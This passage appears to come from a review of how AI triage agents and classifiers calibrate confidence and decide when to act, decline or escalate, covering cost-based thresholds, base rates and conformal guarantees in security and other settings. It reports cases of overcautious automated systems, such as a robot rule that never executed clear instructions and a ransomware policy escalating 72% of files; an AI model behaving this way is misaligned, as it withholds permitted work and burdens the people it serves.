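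Applying an increasing curve to the scores leaves the same cases selected at each coverage, so the ranking term and the whole gap don't change. This follows from the definitions. The five-term bound is a less precise diagnosis, because its terms can add up to more than the gap and a change to the model can affect several of them at once.

As predicted, in experiments with image classifiers using three network designs, temperature scaling consistently reduced expected calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging reorders the cases. Rabanser and Papernot report only preliminary work on language models.

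Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a model gives three explanations probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one alert, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. With T = 2, the top probability falls from 0.6 to 0.55 for the first alert and to 0.46 for the second. Such changes add no new evidence about the case, and researchers have measured only small gains from them.

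### One curve or several

A firm can change the order in which cases are ranked by fitting separate curves to different kinds of case. If an agent's score of 0.8 corresponds to a 90% probability on laptops and its score of 0.85 to a 50% probability on servers, separate curves will rank the laptop case first, whereas a single curve would rank the server case first.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested this idea on patches. They asked 14 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to fix ordinary bugs, fix security vulnerabilities and revise code in response to reviewers' comments. For the vulnerability task, they tested on 1,041 cases from 600 JavaScript and TypeScript repositories and fitted the curves on another 1,615 cases.

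The success rate depended heavily on what counted as a correct fix. At most 12% of a model's vulnerability fixes matched the developer's own fix exactly. Between 16% and 31% brought the code closer to that fix, and between 40% and 73% removed the security scanner's warning without triggering another. A score calibrated on the scanner's results gives only the probability that a fix passes the scanner, which may be higher than the probability that the code is now secure.

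Earlier work used a model's average token probability as the raw score. But most tokens in a patch just copy existing code, so the average hides the one decision that matters. A patch with 99 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3 averages 0.983, while one with all 100 tokens at 0.99 averages 0.99. Their lowest token probabilities, 0.3 and 0.99, differ far more.

With the average token probability as input, a single Platt curve often failed completely, giving nearly the same probability to every vulnerability fix. This happened for 11 of the 14 models when success was measured with the scanner, and for 8 when it was measured by closeness to the developer's fix. With the lowest token probability as input, it happened for two models with the scanner and none with the closeness measure, and the expected calibration error for the rest was between 0.01 and 0.07. So the main problem for vulnerability repair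 was the raw score, not the use of a single curve.

An average-based score can be informative even when its curve collapses. On reviewers' comments, average-based scores ranked right revisions above wrong ones more reliably than the lowest token probability did, yet the curve still collapsed for many models. These scores lie so close together that only a very steep curve can spread them out, and the fitting software penalized steep curves to prevent overfitting. The sorting agent above, whose two scores were 0.09 apart, needed a slope of −36. Rescaling the scores before the fit might have avoided some of the failures, so a firm that sees a flat curve should try rescaling before it discards the score.

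Lin, Liu and colleagues represented the content of each task and proposed patch as a list of numbers, added the raw score, and automatically grouped similar cases. They then fitted a separate Platt curve to each group. For a new case, the method uses the curve of the group it most resembles. If the case fits no group, the method uses either the single overall curve or the raw score. The best settings produced between 3 and 13 groups.

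| Task and measure of success | Calibration error, one curve | Models improved by several curves | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability repair, closer to developer's fix | 0.01–0.06 | 5 of 14 | 0.01 |
| Vulnerability repair, passes scanner | 0.03–0.07 | 9 of 14 | 0.03 |
| Reviewers' comments, closer to final code | 0.09–0.26 | 12 of 14 | 0.16 |

All rows use the lowest token probability. Using several curves helped most with reviewers' comments, which vary widely and differed between the calibration and test sets. These results are probably optimistic because the researchers report the best-performing settings. When they checked two models, choosing good settings required labels for 20–40% of the new cases, or 180 to 360 revisions.

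Low calibration error also makes the scores look more useful for vulnerability repair than they were. Llama-3.1-70B's patches passed the scanner 72.9% of the time, so giving every patch a probability of 0.729 would produce a Brier score of 0.198. The calibrated scores did only slightly better, at 0.19 with either one curve or several, so they were little help in predicting which patches would pass.

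The researchers also tested thresholds for accepting this model's patches. With several curves and one of the newer scores, the share of accepted patches that passed the scanner roughly matched or exceeded the threshold for thresholds up to a limit of 0.77 to 0.85, depending on the score. With average-based scores, the limit was 0.74, about the model's overall success rate. A firm that wanted 90% confidence that a patch would pass the scanner could not have relied on any of these scores.

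The study also found that, on Llama-3.1-70B's vulnerability fixes, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both had errors of 0.04 to 0.05, while temperature scaling had errors of 0.18 and 0.23 on the two measures. The 1,615 cases were evidently enough for isotonic regression. On reviewers' comments, temperature scaling sometimes did better than Platt scaling. For CodeLlama-70B, its error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for Platt scaling, when only exact matches counted, perhaps because it has only one parameter and so fits an unrepresentative calibration set less closely.

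### Calibration at the network boundary

*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) applies these corrections to perimeter triage, which means judging traffic and files as they reach a network. Its model is a small neural network that takes about a millisecond per event to estimate whether the event is an attack, what type of attack it is and how severe it is. Santillana fitted a separate temperature for each output on validation data.

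On UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error for attack type from 0.098 to 0.050. It did not change the predicted attack type for any event, and the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless traffic stayed at 0.983.

The same tests included a Platt-scaled ensemble based on Kitsune, which combines small networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic and flags traffic they reproduce badly as suspicious. Santillana adapted it to connection records and used nine such networks. After Platt scaling, the ensemble's calibration error was only 0.037, but its AUROC was 0.61, not far above chance. Santillana concludes that Platt scaling does not make a useless score useful.

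VX-One's controller combines only yes-or-no decisions and never multiplies probabilities from outputs for separate questions. Santillana proves that the product of two calibrated probabilities can be off by at most 0.25, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Even where multiplication is valid, the calibration errors of the factors don't reliably predict the error of the product. For example, the chance of a serious attack is the chance of an attack times the chance that an attack is serious. On traffic from later days, those two factors had calibration errors of 0.42 and 0.14, but their product had an error of 0.11.

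Santillana trained detectors on Monday-to-Thursday traffic from another public collection, CIC-IDS2017, and tested them on Friday's traffic, which included port scans, a type of attack missing from the training data. VX-One's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40, and the other trained detectors did about as badly.

Refitting the curve didn't help much. Santillana treated Friday's two attack waves as separate days and fitted a new Platt curve to labels from the first, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. On the port scans that followed, the Brier score improved only from 0.539 to 0.504. Reporting the true share of attacks for every event would have scored 0.247, though nobody would have known that share in advance. VX-One's AUROC on the port scans was 0.56, only slightly better than chance, and fitting an increasing curve to its scores couldn't improve their ranking. Retraining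 the network on the first wave raised the AUROC to as much as 0.84, but the probabilities remained as badly calibrated as before.

Declining didn't reliably catch unfamiliar attacks either. Santillana left one type of attack at a time out of training and had VX-One decline whenever its highest probability for any type, including "normal", was below 0.5. On UNSW-NB15, it declined an average of 37.5% of the unfamiliar attacks. On a random split of CIC-IDS2017, its calibration error on familiar traffic was below 0.001, but it declined almost none of the unfamiliar attacks, and only 17.8% when the threshold was raised to 0.99. It classified most of the rest as normal traffic, often with a probability above 0.999.

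## The case for acting only above a cost-based threshold

The confidence threshold below which an agent declines to act, whether 0.5 or 0.99, needs a justification. Advocates of acting on calibrated confidence derive the threshold from the costs of mistakes. Once a firm has a probability it can trust and has decided how bad each mistake would be, it can calculate which action has the lowest expected cost.

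### Chow's reject option

The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. If the system's most probable answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. Rejecting has a lower penalty when 1 − p is greater than c, so the system should reject whenever p is at most 1 − c, which is how *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule.

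If a rejection costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the threshold is 0.9. With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so rejecting is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as a mistake.

This version gives every mistake the same cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers the general version, in which each kind of mistake has its own cost. The system chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost, unless the cost of rejecting the case is lower.

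### Isolate, close or decline

Suppose a firm sets the cost of a wrong isolation at 20, a missed attack at 100 and a human review at 2, and right decisions cost nothing. Only the ratios matter, so the units could be anything. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Assume for now that isolating the machine would stop the attack and that a review always ends in the right decision. The expected costs are:

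- isolate: 20(1 − p)
- close: 100p
- decline: 2

Isolating costs no more than a review if 20(1 − p) ≤ 2, which means p is at least 0.9. Closing costs no more than a review if 100p ≤ 2, which means p is at most 0.02. Between those values, the agent should abstain.

| p | Isolate | Close | Decline | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 1 | 2 | Close |
| 0.16 | 16.8 | 16 | 2 | Decline |
| 0.77 | 4.6 | 77 | 2 | Decline |
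| 0.95 | 1 | 95 | 2 | Isolate |

If the agent could not decline, it would isolate whenever p was above 1/6. At p = 1/6, isolating and closing both have an expected cost of about 16.7, so a review is worthwhile for some alerts if it costs less than that.

The Platt-scaled ensemble, which assigned unanimous votes a confidence of 0.77, would still never isolate a machine, because even its unanimous isolations would cost 4.6 on average, more than twice as much as a review. To change this, the firm could improve the agent's evidence or reduce the cost of mistakes. If isolations ended automatically after an hour and a wrong one cost only 8, the threshold would fall to 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 and the unanimous cases would qualify for isolation. For a hospital's only scheduling server, where a wrong isolation might cost 400, the threshold would be 0.995.

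Delay in review also lowers the threshold. Suppose declining costs 2 if the alert is harmless but 10 if it is real, because the intruder stays active until an analyst arrives. The expected cost of declining is then 2 + 8p, and the threshold for isolating falls to 18/28, or about 0.64. The same ensemble would isolate at raw scores of about 0.8 and above. The rule therefore depends heavily on the real cost of a review, which a later section examines.

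The firm also has to calculate the cost of an action separately from the diagnosis. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the accountant's login was harmless, a 38% chance that the thief has only the password, and a 57% chance that the thief also has a foothold on the laptop. If the thief has only the password, isolating the laptop costs 20 for the interruption and 100 for the attack that continues. The expected cost of isolating is therefore 0.05 × 20 + 0.38 × 120 = 46.6. A review costs far less, even though the 0.95 chance of an attack is above the threshold of 0.9.

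*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. Calibration is a weaker requirement than exact knowledge, and by Gopalan and Hu's result it is enough to make the rule the best policy for someone who sees only the score, though someone with more information about the case could do better.

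### When more evidence is worth its cost

The agent can often run another check before it calls an analyst. Suppose p is 0.5, so the cheapest action is to decline, at a cost of 2. A scan of the laptop would give the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not there is an intruder. If the scan finds something, p rises to 0.95 and isolating the laptop costs 1. If it finds nothing, p falls to 0.05 and the agent declines, at a cost of 2. The two results are equally likely, so the average cost after a scan is 1.5, and the scan is worth running if it costs less than the 0.5 it saves over declining immediately.

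A scan that is right 99% of the time would be worth up to 1.4, because a negative result would also let the agent close the alert. A scan that is right 80% of the time would be worth nothing, because it would move p to 0.8 or 0.2 and the agent would decline in both cases.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves a general condition of this kind for robots that can execute an instruction, refuse it or ask a question. Asking is best only if the cost of asking plus the expected cost of the decision after the reply is lower than the cost of the best immediate action.

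Derner also tested a rule for choosing whether to execute an instruction, refuse it or ask a question, with thresholds derived entirely from costs. The rule assigned a cost of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking an unnecessary question. The system sampled ten verdicts from a language model and had the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction was. A logistic regression fitted on 432 household instructions converted the verdicts and ratings into probabilities.

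On 441 other household instructions, the rule had an average cost of 0.28 across three small models, each run with and without a reasoning step. Asking the models directly what to do gave an average cost of 0.83, and stating the costs in the prompt reduced that to 0.57. With the rule, the models executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but each decision needed eleven model calls instead of one. In two new robot settings, the rule's average cost was significantly lower than that of the prompt with costs for only two of the six configurations. A prompt that states the costs may therefore be good enough for some models.

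The study also includes a real case like the ensemble stuck at 0.77. Derner tried a version that used only the ten votes, which were usually unanimous. In two configurations, the calibrated probability after a unanimous "clear" verdict fell below the cost-based threshold, so the system never executed a clear instruction.

One of them was Gemma 4 without reasoning. On the household test instructions, 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" verdicts were wrong, so caution was reasonable. In the new settings, all 42 unanimous "clear" verdicts were right, but the system still asked a needless question each time. Its average cost there was 0.271, and a slightly different fit would have reduced it to 0.039. When most cases share one score, a small calibration error can change the decision on all of them. Adding the model's ratings, which vary more than the votes, avoided the problem.

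### Choosing the threshold from past cases

A firm can also choose a threshold without the formula, by trying many on a calibration set and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a similar method that finds two thresholds by minimizing total cost. In theory the method is equivalent to Chow's rule with unequal costs, but the paper cites research in which it did better than the rule on real data.

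*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) shows how to search for a threshold, using 47,837 IT support tickets in eight categories. The mistakes are therefore misrouted requests, not missed attacks. A correct automatic route has a cost of 0, a human review 1 and a wrong route 5. With these values, automatic routing has a lower expected cost than human review when the probability that the route is correct is above 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

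Gupta trained a logistic regression on the words in 33,486 tickets and tried five thresholds on another 4,784. The cheapest was 0.60. On the remaining 9,567 tickets, the results were:

| Threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Right among those | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
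| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The best threshold differs from the break-even probability because the classifier was underconfident. Judging from the table, it was right on about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, which is above break-even, and on about 73% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. A raw score of 0.60 therefore corresponded roughly to a true probability of 0.80. Applying a threshold of 0.80 to the raw scores would have sent many tickets to people unnecessarily.

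For a fine-tuned neural network, the search selected 0.90, the highest threshold available. A threshold chosen for one model's raw scores therefore can't simply be reused for another's.

Gupta also gave 1,000 test tickets to four small language models from 2024 and 2025, with and without worked examples. The best was right 47.7% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the models were given only the category names and at most 24 examples. After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt declined every ticket at the 0.80 threshold. The eighth routed 19 tickets, all correctly.

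Declining everything costs 1 per ticket, whereas routing everything with the best of these models would cost about 2.6. The rule limited the damage from weak classifiers, but it left people with nearly all the work.

The costs of 1 and 5 are illustrative, so for the logistic regression, Gupta repeated the search with 16 pairs of costs. For 14 of the pairs, the chosen policy beat both routing everything and declining everything. Gupta assumes that people always route declined tickets correctly and doesn't test whether a threshold still works on later tickets.

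A security firm would find this search harder because it has few confirmed attacks to learn from. To be 95% confident that at most 2% of the alerts it closes are attacks, it would need to thoroughly investigate about 150 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks. The next section covers methods for choosing a threshold that meets such a limit.

### A two-threshold policy for ransomware

*Agentic SABRE* (Kabuye, Issac and Neera, 2026) applies a three-way rule to ransomware, with one threshold for risk and another for uncertainty. One neural network processes features of a program file, and another processes data on how a running program uses storage and memory. A third combines their outputs into a risk score. The first two networks run many times on each case with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The spread of a network's outputs measures its uncertainty,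 and the rule uses the larger of the two spreads.

Each threshold has a stricter version for automatic containment. With the published values for the main policy, the system does the following:

- contain the program if risk is at least 0.99 and uncertainty is at most 0.229
- otherwise escalate to an analyst if risk is at least 0.999999 or uncertainty is above 0.458
- otherwise allow the program to run

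These values are seriously flawed because the system allows a program with a risk of 0.995 and an uncertainty of 0.3, which meets neither of the first two conditions. They violate the paper's own requirement that the risk threshold for escalation be no higher than the one for containment. If the risk score is a probability, the cost rule would not allow this program, since letting it run has an expected cost of 99.5 under the costs above.

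The thresholds came from a search for the best balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on ransomware and accuracy on harmless programs. Given 138,047 Windows files, the system contained 1.5% of them, escalated 72% and allowed 26%, although the combined classifier misclassified only one. If a review costs 2 and a missed attack costs 100, the escalations would cost 198,876 and the one mistake at most 100. A second policy, meant to reduce escalations, escalated 61 more files than the first.

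The counts add up to the whole collection, so they apparently include files used in training. The paper's text and results table are also inconsistent about whether most of the files are ransomware or harmless, so it is unclear how much of the ransomware the system contained.

Some caution was justified. On separate data about running programs, AUROC for telling ransomware from harmless activity fell from 0.96 with a random split to 0.71 on ransomware families missing from the training data. The uncertainty measure also reduced the share of Windows files the system escalated from 91% to 72%. But sending 72% of files to analysts still saves them little time, and thresholds based on the cost of a review might have prevented this.

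### Rare attacks and the base rate

So far, p has been the probability of an attack in the firm's own stream of alerts. Many systems learn from data in which attacks are far more common than in that stream, so their scores are much too high as estimates of p. Kabuye and colleagues, for example, balanced their training data by adding synthetic examples of the rarer class.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains why rarity matters so much. The example is a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If π is the share of events that are attacks, d the share of attacks that raise an alarm and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

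P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Even a detector that catches every intrusion produces mostly false alarms unless f is tiny:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |

The share of alarms that are real depends much less on the detection rate than on the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces that share only from about 67% to 58%. Axelsson expected staff to ignore the alarms long before false ones reached 100 a day.

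Axelsson's numbers are assumptions, but the problem remains. Cisco, which sells network security products, says attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic. Attacks are more concentrated in the alerts a triage agent handles than in raw traffic, but real compromises can still be very rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

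A firm that knows its base rate can correct the score. The odds of an attack are p/(1 − p), and the correction is

new odds = old odds × (attack odds in use / attack odds in the fitting data).

Suppose the firm fitted its curve on data in which half the cases were attacks, and the agent reports 0.95, which is odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19. If only 1% of the firm's alerts are attacks, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99 in use, compared with 1 to 1 in the fitting data. Dividing by 99 gives corrected odds of 19/99 = 0.19, or a probability of about 0.16. In the Platt formula, the same correction adds log 99, or about 4.6, to B.

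The next table applies the cost rule after the correction. The last two columns show which scores from the balanced data would justify closing or isolating.

| Share of attacks in use | True probability at a score of 0.95 | Cheapest action | Close if score is at most | Isolate if score is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | Isolate | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.68 | Decline | 0.16 | 0.988 |
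| 1% | 0.16 | Decline | 0.67 | 0.9989 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | Close | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

When one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the agent should close an alert with a score of 0.95, because the true probability of an attack is just under 0.02. When one in 100 is an attack, the agent should isolate a machine only on evidence that is at least 891 times as common in attacks as in harmless cases. Perhaps few agents have evidence that strong. A correct version of the cost rule may therefore rarely let an agent isolate anything, but the base-rate objection doesn't refute the rule.

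The correction assumes that attacks and harmless cases each look the same as in the fitting data and that only the mix has changed. It also needs a good estimate of the new mix, since a bad one can make the results worse. Derner estimated the mix of instructions in the new robot settings from the models' unlabelled answers. Adjusting the probabilities to that estimate raised the average cost from 0.052 to 0.213.

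How rare attacks are also affects published calibration figures. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects malicious instructions hidden in text, varied the share of attacks while leaving the detector's scores unchanged. The calibration error over all cases changed, while measures taken only on attacks stayed the same. A low calibration error on a test set with many attacks is therefore weak evidence of good calibration where attacks are rare.

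### Fixing the false positive rate instead

Cisco argues that, for many detection products, the false positive rate is a better basis for scores than the probability of an attack. That probability depends on how common attacks are and what they look like. Attackers change their methods when detectors improve, so labelled attacks only show what past attacks looked like. Cisco instead calibrates scores to the false positive rate, which is measured on harmless traffic, because that traffic is plentiful and more stable.

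*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes the method. The method runs the detector on a large set of harmless cases and records what share of them score above each possible threshold. It then maps raw scores to a fixed scale, where 0.3 means that 1 in 100 harmless cases would score at least as high, 0.5 means 1 in 1,000 and 0.7 means 1 in 10,000.

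A customer might log traffic at a score of 0.1, raise an alert at 0.3 and block at 0.5. When Cisco retrains the detector, it refits the scale so that a threshold of 0.5 still blocks about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Platt scaling doesn't guarantee this, because the false positive rate at a given probability can change from one model to the next.

The method needs many harmless cases but no labelled attacks. Estimating a false positive rate f to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, takes roughly 4/(r²f) harmless cases. For a relative error of 25%, that is 64,000 cases if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 640,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

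Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions, using 59,706 harmless ones to fit the scale and another 139,315 to check it. At a target of 0.1%, the actual false positive rate was 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, it was 0.0093%, but that figure is based on only 13 false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 0.016%. Both sets came from a random split of the same data, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the scale remains when harmless activity changes.

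The same test shows that a false positive rate doesn't reflect how common fraud is. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 83% of the fraud. About 0.17% of the transactions were fraudulent, so about 59% of those it flagged were fraud. If fraud were ten times rarer, both rates would stay the same, but only about one flagged transaction in eight would be fraud. That could easily change whether blocking was worthwhile.

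| | Calibrated probability | Calibrated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Labelled attacks and harmless cases | Harmless cases only |
| What must stay stable | Attacks, harmless activity and the base rate | Harmless activity |
| What it shows | How likely this case is to be an attack | How often harmless cases score this high |
| What a firm must add to choose an action | Costs | Costs, the base rate and how often attacks score this high |

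A customer who sets a fixed false positive rate therefore still has to consider the base rate of attacks when choosing a threshold. Suppose the customer wants nine in ten automatic isolations to be right and its detector catches 80% of attacks. If 1% of cases are attacks, the false positive rate can be no higher than about 1 in 1,100. If 0.1% are attacks, the limit falls to about 1 in 11,000.

Cisco's approach suits a vendor that sells one detector to many customers, since the vendor can't know each customer's base rate or costs. It also suits low-impact actions such as logging, where the main concern is volume. A firm deciding whether to isolate a particular machine, close the alert or pay for a review needs an estimate of the probability, even a rough one.

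## The case for a guaranteed limit on wrong actions

The cost-based rule needs roughly accurate probabilities, and a firm may have little evidence that its agent produces them. Supporters of a second view would have the firm set a limit on how often the agent makes a wrong automatic decision, then use a statistical procedure to find a rule for acting that stays within that limit. The agent's score doesn't have to be a probability. The limit holds even if the score is poor, though the agent then declines more cases.

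### Split conformal prediction

The main tool is conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

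Suppose the agent has to choose between the same three explanations as before for logins like the accountant's: travel, a stolen password, or a stolen password plus a foothold on the laptop. The firm knows the true explanation for 199 past logins, and it will tolerate wrong actions on 5% of new ones. The "split" version of the method, which keeps these cases apart from the training data, has four steps:

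1. For each past login, compute 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true explanation. A high score means that the truth looked unlikely to the agent.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the limit and n the number of past cases. Here that is 0.95 × 200, the 190th smallest. Say it is 0.6.
3. For a new login, keep every explanation that scores at most 0.6, which means a probability of at least 0.4.
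4. Act if exactly one explanation remains. Otherwise decline.

| Travelling | Password only | Password and foothold | Explanations kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1 | Isolate the laptop |
| 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 2 | Decline |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0 | Decline |

If the new login is like the old ones, the score of its true explanation is equally likely to land in any of 200 positions among the old scores. The procedure drops the true explanation only if that score lands in the top ten, which happens 5% of the time. A wrong action happens only when the one explanation left is wrong, which means the procedure has dropped the true one. So at most 5% of logins lead to a wrong action.

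This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so the firm can skip recalibration. Applying a Platt curve to all the scores would change the threshold but not which explanations remain. The firm still needs labelled cases, at least 19 for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list and the agent has to keep every explanation.

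*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to the average of any loss that never grows as the system becomes more cautious. A firm could count the wrong isolation of a hospital's scheduling server as a loss of 1 and that of a laptop as 0.05. If no loss exceeds 1, the procedure picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the new case going as badly as possible. The guarantee also requires that the most cautious setting always meet the limit, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states. For an agent, that setting is to decline everything. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a mobile phone, to limit the rate of harmful actions among those they carry out.

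### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the new login is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the statistics. Independent draws from an unchanging stream of alerts meet this condition, but a new kind of attack or an adversary who adapts can break it. Some methods try to avoid relying on exchangeability. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested one on a medical language model that kept learning during use. The running error rate never crossed the limit in 20 runs at each of three limits.

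Even under exchangeability, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have collected. With one particular set of 199 cases, the true rate of dropped explanations will usually be between 2.5% and 8%, and a firm that sets its threshold only once will keep the rate that set produced.

The 5% is also an average over kinds of cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee the rate for every individual case. A method can guarantee the rate for each of a few groups if each group has its own calibration set. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this approach to agents that call software tools. When an agent pays an invoice, a single limit on the whole payment can hide frequent errors in the few fields where an error is dangerous,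 so the method sets a separate limit for each type of field.

For alert triage, the most important groups are attacks and harmless alerts. If 1% of alerts are attacks, an agent can meet a 5% limit on wrong actions by closing every alert. Calibrating on attacks alone gives a limit that holds among attacks, however rare they are, but the firm needs enough labelled attacks to do this.

### Wrong actions and selective error

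A limit on wrong actions among all cases is a different promise from a limit on selective error, the error rate among the cases on which the agent acts. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, builds a theory on the relation between them:

wrong actions as a share of all cases = action rate × selective error.

Here are three agents that each receive 1,000 alerts:

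| Alerts acted on | Wrong actions | Share of all alerts | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 4% | 5% |
| 40 | 40 | 4% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

All three meet a 5% limit on wrong actions, including the one that is wrong every time it acts. The limit is still useful for estimating how much damage the agent could do in a month. But an analyst deciding whether to trust the agent's decision to isolate a machine needs to know the selective error.

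Li also shows where a model's errors go when it starts to decline cases. Suppose the model's best guess is wrong on a share B of all cases. Then

B = R + D + M,

where R is the share on which the agent acts wrongly and D the share on which it would have been wrong but declines. M is the share that counts as right only because the firm grades the answers more coarsely. If a model mistakes one password attack for another, for instance, the error disappears from a report that says only "password attack". A model that is wrong on 100 of 1,000 alerts might therefore cause 30 wrong actions, leave 60 errors for analysts to sort out and hide 10 behind broad categories.

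Li calls this error conservation. It follows directly from the definitions, but it helps check a vendor's claim of a low rate of wrong actions, because the vendor can lower R without improving the model. M was tiny in Li's one test with finer labels, where the broader categories hid an error in only about one of 47,425 attack alerts.

Li adds a minimum action rate ρ to rule out agents that meet the limit by doing almost nothing. If the agent acts on at least a fraction ρ of all cases and acts wrongly on at most a fraction α of all cases, then its selective error is at most α/ρ, and it acts correctly on at least ρ − α of all cases. With a 5% limit and an 80% minimum, selective error is at most 6.25%, and the agent acts correctly on at least 75% of cases.

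The firm can check the minimum on fresh, unlabeled cases because it only has to count how often the agent acts. With 1,288 cases, subtracting three percentage points from the observed rate gives a lower bound that holds with 90% confidence. This bound applies to the threshold in use, whereas the limit on wrong actions holds on average over calibration sets, so Li doesn't combine the two into one overall confidence level.

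### Li's tests on network attacks

Li tested the one-answer-left rule on three public collections of network traffic, with six open-weight language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to match each attack to one of two or three techniques from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Li set limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, used 200 labelled attacks for calibration and repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

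In 65 of the 72 combinations of model, data and limit, wrong labels stayed within the limit on all five splits. This test is stricter than the theorem requires, since the theorem guarantees the limit only on average, so the seven failures don't contradict it. At the 5% limit, the agents labelled an average of 83.4% of attacks correctly and 1.5% wrongly, and declined to label the rest.

Li removed normal traffic from the tests, so every alert was a real attack. The formal limit therefore covers mislabelled attacks, but not isolating a machine over a harmless alert or closing an alert about a real attack, which are the mistakes a triage agent most needs to avoid. Choosing between two or three techniques is also far easier than choosing from the whole catalogue of more than 600.

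One agent was nearly useless, which the averages don't show. On traffic from internet-connected devices, Gemma-2 9B acted on 9.9% of attacks at the 5% limit and was wrong on 36.3% of those. It still met the limit because its wrong labels came to 3.6% of all attacks. A minimum action rate of 50% would have excluded it, along with one other combination of model and data. Li found that no single threshold could have raised either one's action rate to 50% while staying within the limit, so the firm would have to accept a looser limit or find a better model.

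Loosening the limit too far can reduce the share of correct labels. On average, that share rose from 70.4% at the 1% limit to 83.4% at 5%, then fell to 81.3% at 10% and 74.5% at 20%. It fell because a 20% limit makes the procedure drop the true answer about 20% of the time, even when the model is wrong less often. On one collection, Qwen-3 8B's best guess was wrong on only 3.3% of attacks, so the procedure could reach 20% only by requiring a probability so high that no technique met it for many attacks. The agent declined those attacks, so it made no wrong decisions but labelled only 78.0% of attacks. A firm can avoid this by applying conformal risk control to the wrong actions themselves, because that procedure looks for the least cautious setting within the limit.

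Li compared the rule with an ordinary tuned threshold only for this model and collection. The tuned threshold was the lowest one that met the limit on the calibration cases. At the 1% limit, both methods labelled 85.8% of attacks correctly and 0.1% wrongly. At 5%, the tuned threshold let the model label every attack, 96.7% of them correctly, compared with 95.9% under the conformal rule. (Li's table gives 100% instead of 96.7%, which can't be right if 3.3% of the labels were wrong.) The conformal rule's advantage is its proof, which the tuned threshold lacks.

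### Limiting errors among the actions taken

Selective error, the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, is harder to limit than the number of wrong actions. As the agent becomes less cautious, the number of wrong actions can't fall, but selective error can rise or fall depending on whether the agent gets the next case it accepts wrong or right. Conformal risk control doesn't directly apply to a quantity that can move in both directions.

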